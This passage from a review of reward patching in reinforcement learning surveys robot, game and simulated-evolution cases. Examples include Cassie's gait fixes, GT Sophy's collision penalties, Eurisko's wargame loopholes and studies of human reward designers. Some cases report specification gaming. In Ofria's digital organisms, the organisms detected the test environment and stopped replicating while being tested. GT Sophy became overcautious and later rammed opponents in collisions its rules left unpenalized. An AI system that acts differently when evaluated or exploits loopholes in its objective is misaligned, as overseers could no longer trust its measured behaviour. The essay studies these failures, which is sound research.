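Xie and colleagues put it back without writing a reward for stepping. They ran the old policy in simulation and added random noise to its commands, so that the robot kept drifting away from its usual cycle of motion. In each state the robot reached, they recorded the command that the old policy would have given without the noise. They call these recordings DASS samples, for "Deterministic Action Stochastic State". They then trained a new policy to maximize

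J = J_reward − w·J_copy

J_reward is the expected total of the new reward. J_copy is the average squared difference between the new policy's commands and the recorded ones. The weight w sets how strongly training keeps the new policy close to the old behavior. Each update used 3,000 recorded samples and 3,000 fresh ones from the new policy.

The noise matters because a run without it contains no examples of recovering from a mistake. In a test of copying alone, a small network trained on 600 noisy samples scored 394 during 400 control steps, almost the same as the original policy. A network trained on samples without noise scored 66.

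With the recordings included, the same reward that had led Cassie to stand still produced a policy that stepped in place with a much steadier pelvis. The policy also worked on the real robot. The researchers repeated the process for walking at up to 0.8 meters per second.

The objective in this method favors policies that stay close to the old one and keep the pelvis steady. According to the nearest-unblocked argument, this kind of search is risky, but it worked here because the shaking was the only thing wrong with the old policy. Staying close to the old behavior is a problem when that behavior is fundamentally bad, as with the AI that drugs people to make them happy.

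Later rounds dealt with style. The policies still moved noisily, so the researchers trained one solely to reduce joint accelerations, again with samples from an earlier policy, and the robot put its feet down more softly and quietly. Earlier policies had also lifted the feet only about 10 centimeters, so the researchers penalized any lift below 20 centimeters, and Cassie learned to lift its feet up to that height while still walking well. When they laid boards in front of the real robot, the high-stepping policy stumbled on them and recovered after several steps. The researchers report no new fault from either change. The real robot's left and right steps were uneven, much more so than in simulation, but the researchers didn't find the cause.

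In each of these rounds, the researchers replaced the reward with a new one aimed only at the change they wanted. They did this to avoid the cumbersome rewards and unexpected changes they had warned about. It also keeps penalties from building up as they did in the five-behavior example. The researchers trained each new policy from scratch, and the recordings were its only link to the previous policy.

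It also limits what we can learn from Cassie about ordinary patching, because most engineers keep the old reward and add to it. Xie and colleagues don't report trying the obvious patch of keeping the reward for copying the stepping motion and subtracting points for pelvis rotation. That might have fixed the shaking in one round or produced some other odd way of stepping.

*SHOES* (2026) describes a similar problem with a four-legged robot that had to adapt to changed hardware. The researchers first trained a policy with the usual reward terms for posture and gait, then froze that network and adapted the robot's behavior on top of it. When they kept the old shaping terms during adaptation, the robot tended to stand still or walk very cautiously. The fix was to set all of those terms to zero. The frozen network already produced the gait, so it could preserve the old behavior without them, much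 as the recordings did for Cassie.

### Rewards published without their history

More often, a paper gives the final reward and a few remarks about what went wrong along the way. A well-known example is *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), in which researchers taught Minitaur, a small four-legged robot with eight motors, to walk by training directly on the real machine. The reward gives points for distance and subtracts points for large joint accelerations, rolling sideways, and folding the front legs under the body. The researchers found the roll and leg penalties necessary because the robot often failed in those two ways.

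Those two penalties look like patches, but readers can't tell from the paper which came first. The roll penalty may have led Minitaur to fold its legs, if the folding began only after that penalty was added. If both behaviors were present from the start, they were separate faults and each penalty fixed one.

*Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) appears to describe the same experiment, with the same robot and the same 160,000 control steps, but some details differ. It lists a penalty on pitch (tipping forward or backward) where the other paper lists roll, and it describes the leg fault as extending the front legs under the robot rather than folding them. One description may be a mistake, or the reward may have changed between the two write-ups. Either way, it would be unwise to reconstruct a sequence of fixes from such a list.

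A list of reward terms can also miss fixes that don't involve the reward. In simulation, Minitaur could get stuck diving forward and falling. The researchers say their algorithm escaped this behavior because it kept the robot's actions more random for longer, rather than because of any penalty.

In *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026) trained a policy for the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, with five reward terms and 14 penalties. In earlier attempts, the policy had driven joints to their limits for single time steps, so they penalized this with a weight of −100, the largest in the reward. The robot's calves had also scraped the ground when it walked backward. Penalizing thigh and calf contact stopped the scraping and made the robot more stable. With the final policy, the real robot moved at up to 2 meters per second and stayed upright through three increasingly hard kicks.

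Dowdy and Chagas Vaz report at least two successful patches and no new fault, which is consistent with the behavior settling. But they don't give the order of the patches or the number of rounds, so the scraping might have been there from the start, or it might have begun when the robot learned to keep its joints away from their limits and so carried its legs differently.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning and Value Optimization for Challenging Quadruped Locomotion* gives no dates for its reward terms, but readers can still trace how the incentives relate from one term to the next. The robot earns points for placing its feet on targets, two feet at a time. The researchers added a reward for keeping its feet on the previous targets so that it wouldn't lift them off immediately. A motionless robot can also collect that reward in full, which is another reason the robot needed the reward for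 swinging its legs.

A separate part of the system then chooses where the feet should go. It searches for the targets with the highest expected score for the walking policy. Those targets keep the robot stepping in place, because that score does not depend on going anywhere in particular. This is another case of an omitted requirement, so the researchers added a term for moving in a chosen direction.

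The reward for staying on targets helped create the need for the leg-swinging reward, as critics of patching would expect. However, the researchers describe the purpose of each term rather than a series of training runs. They may have foreseen that the robot would stand still and written both terms at the same time.

Some recent papers add single steps of this kind:

- In *Reference-Free Humanoid Skateboarding via Termination-Shaped Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training ended a run if the humanoid put both feet on the board or turned too far out of line. These endings became rare, and the researchers no longer saw any exploit they had previously identified. But the pushing foot stayed near the ground about 92 percent of the time, in a small shuffle rather than a full swing of the leg. They relate this style to the incentives in the reward. It isn't clear whether the shuffle replaced an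 earlier exploit or had been there from the start.
- In *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026), a humanoid stopped in front of stepping stones and balance beams, because crossing them risked a fall. The researchers added a bonus for keeping the forward speed within a band around the command. They report one fault and one fix, so there is no sequence to follow.
- *Learning to Recover* (2025) has something most of these accounts lack, which is a comparison. A fallen robot with wheels on its legs had to stand up, and a penalty discouraged it from moving its joints far from their default angles. The baseline policy held its front legs back and tried to rise on its hind legs alone. With the same reward terms, but with shaping that changed over the course of an episode, success rose from 96.4 to 99.1 percent across 2,048 starting positions. That cuts the failures from about 74 to 18.

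The last of these is better evidence that a penalty caused a fault than any before-and-after account, because the two policies had the same training settings and, apart from the penalty, the same reward. The fault is a small overcorrection in the front legs only.

*Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026) logs many rounds of changes that an AI agent made to the training of a four-legged robot. The log mainly tracks speed errors and whether training runs finished. It shows that extra terms for torque and symmetry made training unstable, but it doesn't describe what the robot looked like when it walked.

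### Jumping creatures and organisms that played dead

Some of the clearest sequences come from simulated evolution. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate designs, scores each one, and copies the best with random changes. The score works like a reward, although the algorithm often changes a simulated creature's body as well as its movements. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers whose algorithms surprised them.

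Peter Krčah bred creatures made of blocks to jump as high as possible. He first scored each creature by the greatest height that its center of gravity reached. Most of the resulting creatures were about 15 centimeters tall and jumped about 7 centimeters, but occasionally evolution produced a tall tower that scored well without moving.

Krčah then changed the score to the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground, so a motionless tower now scored nothing. Some of the new creatures seemed to jump nearly ten times as high as before, so he watched them. They had a heavy "head" on top of a long thin pole. Each one kicked its foot off the ground, fell head first, and swung the foot high into the air by somersaulting instead of jumping.

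This is displacement, because both scores rewarded height above the ground, which a creature could get from a long body instead of a jump. The similarity prediction fits less well, because the bodies are alike but one creature stands still while the other flings itself over.

Unlike a penalty, the new measure could also raise a creature's score, and the new exploit looked far better than real jumping had under the old measure. Replacing a measure can create a bigger loophole than the one it closes.

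In an earlier experiment, Karl Sims scored block creatures by their average speed over the ground. Evolution produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some of them somersaulting to keep going. Sims then let each creature's stored energy run out before he began to reward movement, so no kind of fall could raise its score. This removed the advantage of being tall, whereas Krčah's fix only changed how a tall body could score well.

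The longest of these sequences comes from Charles Ofria's study of how digital organisms cope with frequent mutations. He wanted to stop the organisms from evolving to replicate faster, so he tested every mutant in a separate environment and removed those that replicated faster than their parents. Replication rates held steady for a while, then began to rise again. The organisms had evolved to detect the test's unchanging inputs and stop replicating whenever they received them.

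Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. The organisms evolved to perform replication-boosting tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test and could still benefit from them afterward. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent in the normal environment and removing any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

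Two of Ofria's fixes each led to a new unwanted behavior before the final one worked. Both behaviors exploited differences between the test and the normal environment. The final fix avoided this by measuring replication in the normal environment.

A sequence can also end because people give up. William Punch used an evolutionary algorithm to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, with an energy model that physicists had supplied. The algorithm put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists changed the model to forbid this, but the next results broke a different physical law, and the physicists then ended the collaboration. A third fix might still have worked, as Ofria's case shows.

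We can't estimate how often fixes fail from these stories. Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising anecdotes and chose what they call a "greatest hits" collection from 90 submissions, so a fix that worked the first time and surprised nobody was unlikely to be included.

### Hand-written collision penalties for a racing agent

GT Sophy is an AI driver that Sony AI trained with reinforcement learning to race in the PlayStation game Gran Turismo Sport. It isn't a robot, but its designers relied on penalty terms and have described several rounds of them in order. People wrote these penalties by hand, whereas later work on the same game uses language models to design rewards.

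Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) explains that racing drivers have to risk some contact to overtake. Human referees called stewards decide who was to blame for a collision and whether to penalize it. The agent's software could detect contact but could not assign blame.

The team first penalized every collision. In tests against expert players at Polyphony Digital, the game's developer, the agent was sometimes too cautious, braking around other cars and giving way when they approached. It lost points even when an opponent drove into it, so keeping its distance was often the best policy. To show the effect more clearly, the team trained an agent with very large collision penalties. It pulled over to the side of the road, waited for everyone else to pass, and then drove alone. Because the team raised the penalty on purpose, it is fairly clear that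 the penalty caused this overcorrection.

The team next tried to penalize only the collisions that the agent caused. They considered training a classifier to assign blame but didn't have enough labeled collisions. Instead they wrote rules based on the data they had and on conversations with stewards. Under each of the several sets of rules they tried, the agent found ways to hit opponents without losing points. Just over a week before a public race in July 2021, it was pushing cars out of the way and blocking aggressively. The testers warned that stewards would throw it out of the race.

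This case fits the idea of the nearest unblocked strategy better than any other recorded case. Pushing a car aside could help the agent win. The rules penalized some collisions, and the agent turned to the ones that were not penalized. The two kinds of collision differed mainly in whether a rule assigned blame. Armstrong's vase-breaking robot behaves in much the same way.

In the last week, the team switched to a sum of three penalties:

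- a small one for any contact with another car;
- one for hitting a car from behind, which grew with the square of the difference in speed;
- for one of the tracks, one for collisions that were probably the agent's fault, such as sideswiping a car on a straight.

The small penalty closed the loopholes because it applied to every contact. The other two penalties punished obvious offenses heavily without making the agent avoid other cars altogether. At the July race, the AI drivers received a total of two collision infractions and one warning, and the human drivers received one infraction. The AI team narrowly lost on points, but it won a second event in October after further improvements.

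A penalty for any collision had caused trouble in the first round but worked later. Sony AI credits two other changes for the later success. The agent had become better at driving close to other cars, thanks to larger networks, better algorithms and better information about its opponents. It had also trained against a better mix of opponents.

The scoring formula from the previous section helps explain the first of these. A clumsy driver can't race closely without hitting opponents, so for that driver a penalty on contact is in effect a penalty on racing. As the driver improves, it can race closely with fewer collisions and so loses fewer points. The same penalty weight can therefore cause overcorrection in a weak policy but be about right for a strong one.

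To test the effect of training opponents, the team trained five agents from scratch against each of three groups, then raced them against the October version of GT Sophy. Agents that had trained only against the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions. Those that had trained against aggressive drivers learned to keep away from other cars and weren't very competitive. Agents that had trained against a mixed, mostly well-behaved group did best on both collisions and competitiveness. All 15 agents probably used the final reward. If so, both of the old faults came back without any change to the penalties.

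This makes it hard to say how much the three penalties achieved on their own. The team also trained a batch of agents before the July race and picked the best ones through testing. The sequence of fixes did settle, but penalties, driving skill, training opponents and selection all contributed.

### Eurisko and the wargame directors

A comment under Armstrong's *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* tells the Eurisko story by quoting Lenat, the program's creator. The quoted passage comes from Lenat's *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (1983), and Lenat's *Nature of Heuristics III* gives a longer account of the tournaments.

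In the wargame, each player spent a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships, under more than a hundred pages of rules. Eurisko altered fleet designs, simulated battles between them, and derived new design rules from the differences between winners and losers. Most players at the 1981 tournament brought about 20 ships, each with one enormous gun. Eurisko won with a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armored, with many small weapons. The fleet also had a tiny, agile ship that almost nothing could hit. If a battle went badly, the fleet could leave that ship alone at the front, withdraw the others for repairs, and effectively start again.

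The directors then banned repairs, which made the tiny ship nearly worthless, and slowed the exchange of damaged ships for fresh ones. Lenat writes that these rule changes "introduced more new synergies (loopholes) than they eliminated", and gives the ship that sank itself as an example. Eurisko won again in 1982, and the directors planned more changes for 1983, including a ban on fuel tanks that ships could drop.

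This is displacement, because the incentive stayed the same throughout: every design was meant to win battles. But it is poor evidence that the substitute will be similar. Lenat reports that most of the 1981 fleet was slow and heavily armored, while most of the 1982 fleet was very fast and had no armor at all. A general design rule did carry over, which was to choose values that were nearly but not quite extreme. Whether the two fleets count as similar or opposite therefore depends on whether one compares the design rules or the ships.

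This case calls for caution, partly because Lenat was describing the success of his own program. He also looked through its output about every 12 hours, removing rules he thought were bad and rewarding the ones he liked, and he credited the win about 60 percent to himself and 40 percent to Eurisko. A contributor to *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win*, a LessWrong discussion, thinks it likely that Lenat won the tournament and used Eurisko as a tool for tedious simulations. If so, the case shows how hard it is to patch a long rulebook against a clever person with a computer, and it is weaker evidence of what an optimizer does alone.

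The directors were also in a weaker position than a robotics engineer, who can retrain a robot the same day. They learned about a loophole when somebody won with it, then revised the rules for the next year's tournament.

### The recorded sequences side by side

The table gives each fix in italics between the behavior before it and the behavior after it.

| Case | Behaviors and fixes | Number of fixes | Why the record stops | Outcome |
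|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassie | Shaking pelvis → *new reward for a steady pelvis* → standing still → *same reward plus samples of the old policy* → steadier stepping; later, noisy movement → *reward for low joint acceleration* → softer steps; low steps → *penalty for low steps* → higher steps | 4 | No reason given | Omitted requirement, then settling |
| Krčah's jumpers | Motionless towers → *score the height of the lowest block* → somersaults | 1 | No later fix reported | Displacement |
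| Sims's walkers | Falling over → *let stored energy run out before scoring* → falling no longer pays | 1 | The fix worked | Settling |
| Ofria's organisms | Faster replication → *remove fast mutants in a test* → playing dead → *randomize the test* → hiding part of the time → *track each line of descent* → no further evasion | 3 | The fix worked | Displacement twice, then settling |
| Punch's carbon atoms | All atoms at one point → *forbid overlap* → another impossible arrangement | 1 | The physicists quit | Displacement |
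| GT Sophy | Too much caution → *penalize only blameworthy collisions* → ramming and blocking → *three combined penalties* → few infractions | 2, with several versions of the first | Good enough to race | Overcorrection, displacement, then settling |
| Eurisko | Slow, armored fleet → *ban repairs and slow the exchange of ships* → fast, unarmored fleet and ships that sink themselves | 1 yearly revision, with another planned | The account ends before the 1983 tournament | Displacement |
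| Go1 quadruped | Joints at their limits, scraping calves → *penalties for both* → no fault reported | At least 2, order unknown | The robot passed its tests | Consistent with settling |
| Footstep quadruped | Feet leave targets → *reward for staying* → staying in place → *reward for swinging the legs*; stepping in place → *term for direction* | 3, order unknown | The robot walked | Overcorrection and an omitted requirement, either seen or foreseen |
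| Minitaur | Tipping over, front legs under the body → *penalties for both* → walking | At least 2, order unknown | The robot walked | No sequence to classify |

Cassie is the only physical legged robot here with fixes in a known order, and its record has no clear case of a fix leading to a new unwanted behavior. All the clear cases come from simulated evolution and games. Legged robots may be easier to fix, but the records are also biased in opposite directions. Collections of anecdotes favor fixes that failed in funny ways, while robotics papers mostly describe rewards that ended up working.

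The fixes that failed tended to block one way of getting a reward and leave others open. Krčah's second score still favored long bodies, Ofria's randomized test could still miss an organism that held back half the time, and Sony AI's rules about blame left some collisions unpenalized. The fixes that held acted on the reward itself. Sims removed the energy that made falling worthwhile, Ofria measured replication in the environment where it counted, and Sony AI penalized every contact. None of these fixes required listing all the remaining loopholes first.

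This pattern is easy to see in hindsight, but Krčah presumably thought the second score measured jumping itself. A fairer test would have designers predict, before retraining, which of their fixes will work.

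## What studies of reward designers show

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, came close to testing whether designers can predict which rewards will work. They showed 11 reinforcement learning practitioners pairs of reward functions and asked which one in each pair better matched an expert's ranking of 12 video clips. They also trained agents on the rewards to check the choices. When participants had only the rewards and the clips, they picked the reward that trained the better agent 65 percent of the time, and six of the 11 did no better than guessing. One complained that it is "very hard" to look at a reward function and guess what will happen.

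The participants chose between whole rewards rather than individual fixes, and they did so in a toy task. But a designer who can't predict what a reward will do has to train a policy and watch it, so the design depends heavily on what they happen to see.

### Thirty experts and a hungry agent

The rewards in that experiment came from an earlier one, reported in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), in which 30 people designed rewards for an agent that moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as few of its 200 steps hungry as possible. It is hungry after any step on which it didn't eat, and it can't eat while thirsty. On each step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks.

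The designer sets the points per step for each of four states: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. Giving one point for every step without hunger and zero otherwise would state the goal exactly, and all the available learning algorithms could learn from that reward. Still, all but one of the participants wrote a more elaborate one.

Most of the participants were PhD students, and all had studied reinforcement learning in depth or used it in research. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings while thinking aloud, with a $10 bonus for the ten best agents. They tried 4.1 different rewards on average. Booth and colleagues then calculated the best policy under each final reward. Of the 30 rewards, 25 led to the right behavior when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners.

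One of the failing rewards gave the agent 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 for being only hungry or only thirsty, and −0.05 for being both. The designer presumably wanted to encourage drinking as a step toward eating, but the agent also earns points for staying at the water and going hungry. In the smaller of the two grids that Booth and colleagues used, the food can be three or nine steps from the water. The agent has a 27 percent chance of becoming thirsty during a three-step walk and a 61 percent chance during a nine-step walk. When the food is far away, the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water.

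The experiment drew new positions for the food and water each time a participant trained an agent. If all 12 arrangements were equally likely, a third of them put the food and water in opposite corners, which was the hard case. A participant who trained only the required three agents would then have had about a 30 percent chance of never seeing it. That participant could have considered the reward finished when it was still wrong for a third of the arrangements.

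The transcripts suggest that so many rewards were wrong because most participants (83 percent) set the numbers by ranking how good or bad each state seemed, and only 30 percent mentioned that points add up over a run. It is easy to overlook this accumulation when setting penalties. One participant noticed that their penalty for being both hungry and thirsty was too heavy, because the agent would incur it on every step of the walk back to the water.

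### Rewards that suit one algorithm

Booth and colleagues also tested whether designers can overfit a reward, meaning that it works well with one algorithm or group of settings but another reward works better across a wider range. They trained agents on 5,196 rewards with Q-learning, a simple algorithm, and ranked the rewards, then changed one setting at a time and ranked them again. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and near 0 when they are unrelated. The values ranged from 0.04 to 0.12. In a smaller comparison of four algorithms on 107 rewards, the values ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

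One reward gave −1 in every state except the best, which earned 0.1. Over a training run, agents with this reward spent about 94,300 steps not hungry when the algorithm discounted later points fairly heavily, and about 12,600 when it discounted them only slightly. Each average comes from 1,000 runs, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The low correlations are harder to interpret because rewards that perform about equally well can easily swap ranks by chance, and each ranking used only ten runs per reward. When Booth and colleagues repeated the most extreme comparison between algorithms with 30 runs, the difference shrank by almost half. The evidence that the performance of some rewards depends heavily on the algorithm is therefore stronger than the evidence that the rankings are unrelated.

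The researchers also found overfitting among the participants. They used three standard algorithms to retrain every reward written by the 22 people who had tried several rewards and ended with one that worked at least in the easy arrangements. For 15 of the 22 (68 percent), a reward the person had abandoned clearly beat their final one with at least one algorithm. One participant abandoned a reward that produced about 138,000 steps without hunger and submitted one that produced about 1,000.

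That 68 percent probably overstates the problem. An abandoned reward counted as clearly better if it gained 20,000 steps over 5,000 runs, an average of only four steps per 200-step run. Each abandoned reward also had three chances to beat the final one, and the comparison didn't use the algorithm settings that the participant had chosen for the final reward. But the result does suggest that later rewards aren't reliably better than earlier ones, and that a patch that helps with one algorithm might do harm with another.

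Booth and colleagues didn't classify the unwanted behavior in each round, so their results show how often designers finish with a bad reward, but not how often a fix produces the next unwanted behavior.

### Whether more revisions help

In Muslimani's first experiment, participants picked the better reward 93 percent of the time when they could see a score for how closely each reward's ranking of the clips matched the expert's. The "expert" ranking came from the task's own measure of success, so the score was more reliable than one based on a person's opinions would be.

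Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested the same kind of score on a harder task. Eleven practitioners with advanced degrees adjusted eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft should land on a pad. All of them could see how many points their weights gave the clips in 15 pairs, and which clip in each pair a human expert preferred. Six also saw the agreement score, which runs from −1 to 1. The researchers then trained agents on each final reward and measured how often they landed on the pad.

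| Saw the agreement score | Weight revisions | Final agreement score | Landings on the pad |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 8 | 0.68 | 0% |
| No | 21 | 0.61 | 0% |
| No | 54 | 0.41 | 0% |
| No | 79 | 0.24 | 0% |
| No | 86 | 0.64 | 99% |
| Yes | 5 | 0.62 | 100% |
| Yes | 16 | 0.42 | 0% |
| Yes | 19 | 0.75 | 60% |
| Yes | 55 | 0.73 | 17% |
| Yes | 80 | 0.76 | 100% |
| Yes | 89 | 0.81 | 99% |

The three people who made at least 80 revisions all succeeded, but so did one who made five. Another person made 79 and ended up with a reward that gave the lander 20 points for crashing. The group with the score averaged 63 percent, compared with 20 percent for the other group, though with 11 people this is only modest evidence.

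Nobody saw a newly trained agent between these revisions, so they weren't full rounds. A fixed set of clips can't show displacement if the new behavior appears only once an agent trains on the revised reward. That may be why a reward with an agreement score of 0.68 produced no successful landings, while one with a score of 0.62 produced a successful landing every time.

*Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games* (2025) included retraining. A human expert revised the reward weights for a racing agent over five iterations. At first the agent never succeeded, and 94 percent of its attempts ran out of time. It then improved quickly, although the expert's large changes sometimes made it worse. Revision mostly helped in this study, but it covered only one expert and one task.

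Some tasks also tolerate a much wider range of reward weights. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) tested rewards for simulated arm movements such as reaching for a target. When the reward had no penalty for effort, changing the weight on distance to the target by a factor of up to 1,000 made hardly any difference, but too large an effort penalty made the arm fail its task. The paper recommends following some basic design rules and then making a few rounds of adjustments, so its results give little reason to expect a long series of fixes.

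### Choosing the next test

In the studies above, designers often stopped with a reward that failed in conditions they hadn't tested. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) treats such failures as a normal part of revising rewards. A designer writes a reward that works in a few environments, later finds one where it fails, adds that environment to the set, and writes a new reward for all of them. This may continue after the robot is in use.

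He and Dragan suggest that the robot should treat each reward as evidence about what the designer wants. In their model, the chance that a designer writes reward w is

P(w) ∝ exp(β · R*(w))

R*(w) is how well the robot would do by the designer's true standards if it optimized w in the environments tested so far. A higher β means a more careful designer. The formula leaves out how w performs anywhere else, so a reward that is terrible on untested roads can be just as likely as a good one. The program uses the rewards it has received to estimate which true standards are plausible, then proposes the environment that should narrow them down most.

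The experiment used a simulated car merging into the left lane, with a reward made of six weighted terms. A simulated designer revised the reward over nine rounds. The estimated reward improved faster when the program chose the environments than when it used random ones or the most crowded ones. Some of the most useful environments looked easy, such as a road with only two other cars, where the current reward made the car crash.

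When the simulated designer could work with several environments at once, its reward approached the true one so quickly that He and Dragan made the designer less accurate so that some errors would remain. This is evidence that repeated revision can converge quickly, but their set-up makes that easy. The simulated designer knows the true standards, and the six terms are enough to express them. The car also plans its route directly, so changing the learning algorithm cannot affect the result. If the reward lacked a necessary term, as with the knee-slamming gait described earlier, reweighting the other terms might never fix the problem.

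The researchers also asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards over four rounds with each way of choosing environments. Seven automatic checks counted faults such as collisions, harsh acceleration and leaving the road. Rewards designed using the program's choices produced the fewest faults in new environments. No group in the study chose its own test cases, so we can't tell how much the program would help an engineer who already picks tests carefully.

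Some of the driving that the experts rated worst, including several near misses, passed all seven checks. Tailgating also passes them. An engineer who relied only on those checks would have stopped too early, but might have caught the problem by also watching the car.

In one version of the simulation, the designer wrote a separate reward for each new environment, rather than one that worked in every environment so far, and the program combined the evidence from all the rewards. Letting the program choose the environments helped in this version too. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) compared designing rewards one environment at a time with designing for all of them at once, and He and Dragan cite it as evidence that separate rewards are less work for the designer. With separate rewards, the designer can also fix a fault in one environment without rebalancing the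 reward for the others.

### Faults left in published driving rewards

Participants in a short experiment might stop sooner than researchers preparing a paper. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) audited the rewards in 19 published papers on self-driving cars and studied ten of them in detail. Researchers behind eight papers told Knox's team how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. This seems to be normal elsewhere too, since 92 percent of the 24 practitioners surveyed by Booth and colleagues had designed their most recent reward that way.

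Knox and colleagues compared two imaginary trips. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it never leaves its parking space. Nine of the ten rewards could score both trips, and seven of those nine gave the trip with the crash a higher score.

They also worked out how many crashes each reward would tolerate before it favored staying parked. Suppose a completed 10-kilometer drive earns 10 points, staying parked earns 0 and crashing halfway earns −50. Five completed drives then cancel out one crash, so the reward favors driving as long as the car crashes less than once every 55 kilometers. By this measure, none of the nine rewards required the car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. The strictest would have accepted about 2,000 times as many crashes. (One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards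 don't apply.)

Training with these rewards may still produce good driving, because a completed drive can outscore both crashing and parking. But ranking crashing above parking matters when the car can't finish safely, for instance in traffic much worse than the designer tested. With a heavier crash penalty, an unskilled car may learn not to move, so Knox and colleagues suggest raising the penalty as the car's driving improves.

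At least 13 of the 19 rewards gave points for a style of driving rather than its results. One penalized every lane change, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver. A racing agent's developers said it took poor lines around the track partly because their reward encouraged it to stay in the center.

Yet Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in these papers. They suggest that the designers would have noticed any such loophole during trial and error and changed the reward to remove it. If so, patching fixed the faults that were obvious in a trained policy but left those that showed up only when someone compared imaginary trips. The training algorithms may also have been too weak to find the loopholes, or researchers whose cars behaved terribly may never have published.

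The audit used eight checks that a person can do by hand, including one for unwanted behavior that the reward encourages. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive way to validate a driving reward, and argues that driving is too complex for a person to realistically check for every unintended incentive.

### What gets published and what gets retold

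Knox and colleagues studied ten papers closely, and only one fully described its reward, its rules for ending a run, the length of its time step and how it discounted later rewards. If papers leave out parts of the final design, they are even less likely to describe earlier versions. *Constraints as Rewards* suggests the same may be true of research on legged robots.

Research in other fields suggests how large the bias toward success could be. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a comparison of ordinary psychology papers with Registered Reports, which journals agree to publish whatever the result. Positive results appeared in 96 percent of the ordinary papers and 44 percent of the Registered Reports. The paper also cites a review of 82 papers that used machine learning to solve equations about fluids. In that review, 93 percent of the papers claimed to beat standard methods,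 but 79 percent of those claims relied on weak comparisons. Neither study covered robot rewards, so we can't use them to determine how many failed patches are missing from robotics papers.

Published successes are weak evidence of how often patches work. Suppose, as a made-up example, that engineers try patches until one works or five have failed. About 97 percent of projects would succeed if each patch had a 50 percent chance of working, and 41 percent would if each had a 10 percent chance. But if only the successful projects produce papers, and the papers give only the final reward, a reader would see a working reward every time in either case.

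An engineer who stops as soon as the tests look good may also accept a faulty policy that passed by luck. Suppose a faulty policy has a one in ten chance of passing. If the engineer tries ten faulty rewards in a row, the chance that at least one of the resulting policies passes is 65 percent. The engineer can reduce this risk by saving some test conditions for the end and not using them to revise the reward.

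Collections of anecdotes have the opposite bias, toward fixes that backfired. The surprising cases that Lehman and colleagues collected had also mostly circulated by word of mouth, which they warn is prone to error and loss. Nobody knows how large either bias is, so we can't assume they cancel out.

Researchers might keep better records of how they design rewards if they got credit for them. In *Reward the Reward Designer*, Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup argue that research on medical decisions should treat reward design as a publishable contribution in its own right. For studying patching, the most useful record would include every version of the reward, from the first to the last, whether or not the project succeeded.

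Booth and colleagues have published data that include the rewards their participants tried and abandoned. Someone could train new agents on each reward several times, in the order the rewards were written, and count how often a revision removed one unwanted behavior and introduced another. The participants' task is much simpler than walking, but the count would include both the fixes that worked and those that failed.

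## Penalties that make a robot do too little

Cassie stood still because its new reward gave it no points for stepping. Robots also stand still under rewards that do give points for walking, when the penalties for moving are larger than those points.

In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) report that high penalties on joint torque and speed led ANYmal, a four-legged robot about the size of a dog, to stand still, while low penalties led to unnatural movement. They explain that standing is "a good local minimum" when movement is heavily penalized. This means that small changes to a standing policy make its score worse, even if a very different policy would score better.

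### Why a clumsy robot stops moving

A tracking term is the part of the reward for matching a commanded speed. The one in *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) gives a robot this many points per time step:

2 exp(−|v − c|² / 0.25)

Here v is the robot's horizontal velocity and c is the commanded one. A perfect match earns 2 points. A motionless robot commanded to walk at 0.5 meters per second still earns 0.74, because the term falls gradually as the error grows. If forward commands were spread evenly between −1 and 1 meter per second, standing still would earn 44 percent of the maximum on average.

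Suppose that an untrained robot staggers forward at 0.3 meters per second. It earns 1.70 points for tracking. If it loses 1.5 points (an invented figure) for slipping, shaking and hitting its shins on the ground, it keeps 0.20 and would earn more by standing still. A skilled walker might lose only 0.4 points and keep 1.6, but training changes the robot's behavior in small steps. The quickest way for a staggering robot to gain points may be to move less.

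Heavier penalties can make it worthwhile for the robot to end the run early. If the penalty for the stagger is 3 points instead of 1.5, the robot loses a net 1.3 points per time step, or 1,300 points over 1,000 steps. If it falls after 20 steps and the fall ends the run, it loses only 26. Standing would score higher than either, but a robot that can't yet balance may learn to fall before it learns to stand.

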